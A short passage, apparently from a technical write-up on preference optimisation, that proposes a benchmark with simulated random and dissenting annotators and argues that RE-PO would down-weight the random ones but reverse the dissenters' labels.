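A better benchmark would simulate both kinds of annotator and include annotator IDs. For example, 5% could label at random and 20% could consistently prefer the shorter answer. The benchmark would then report how much weight each group keeps. Ideally, the random annotators would have weights near zero and the dissenters weights near one. By the arithmetic in the section on reliability weights, RE-PO would give the random annotators weights near zero, but it would reverse the dissenters' labels if they disagreed with the majority on most pairs.
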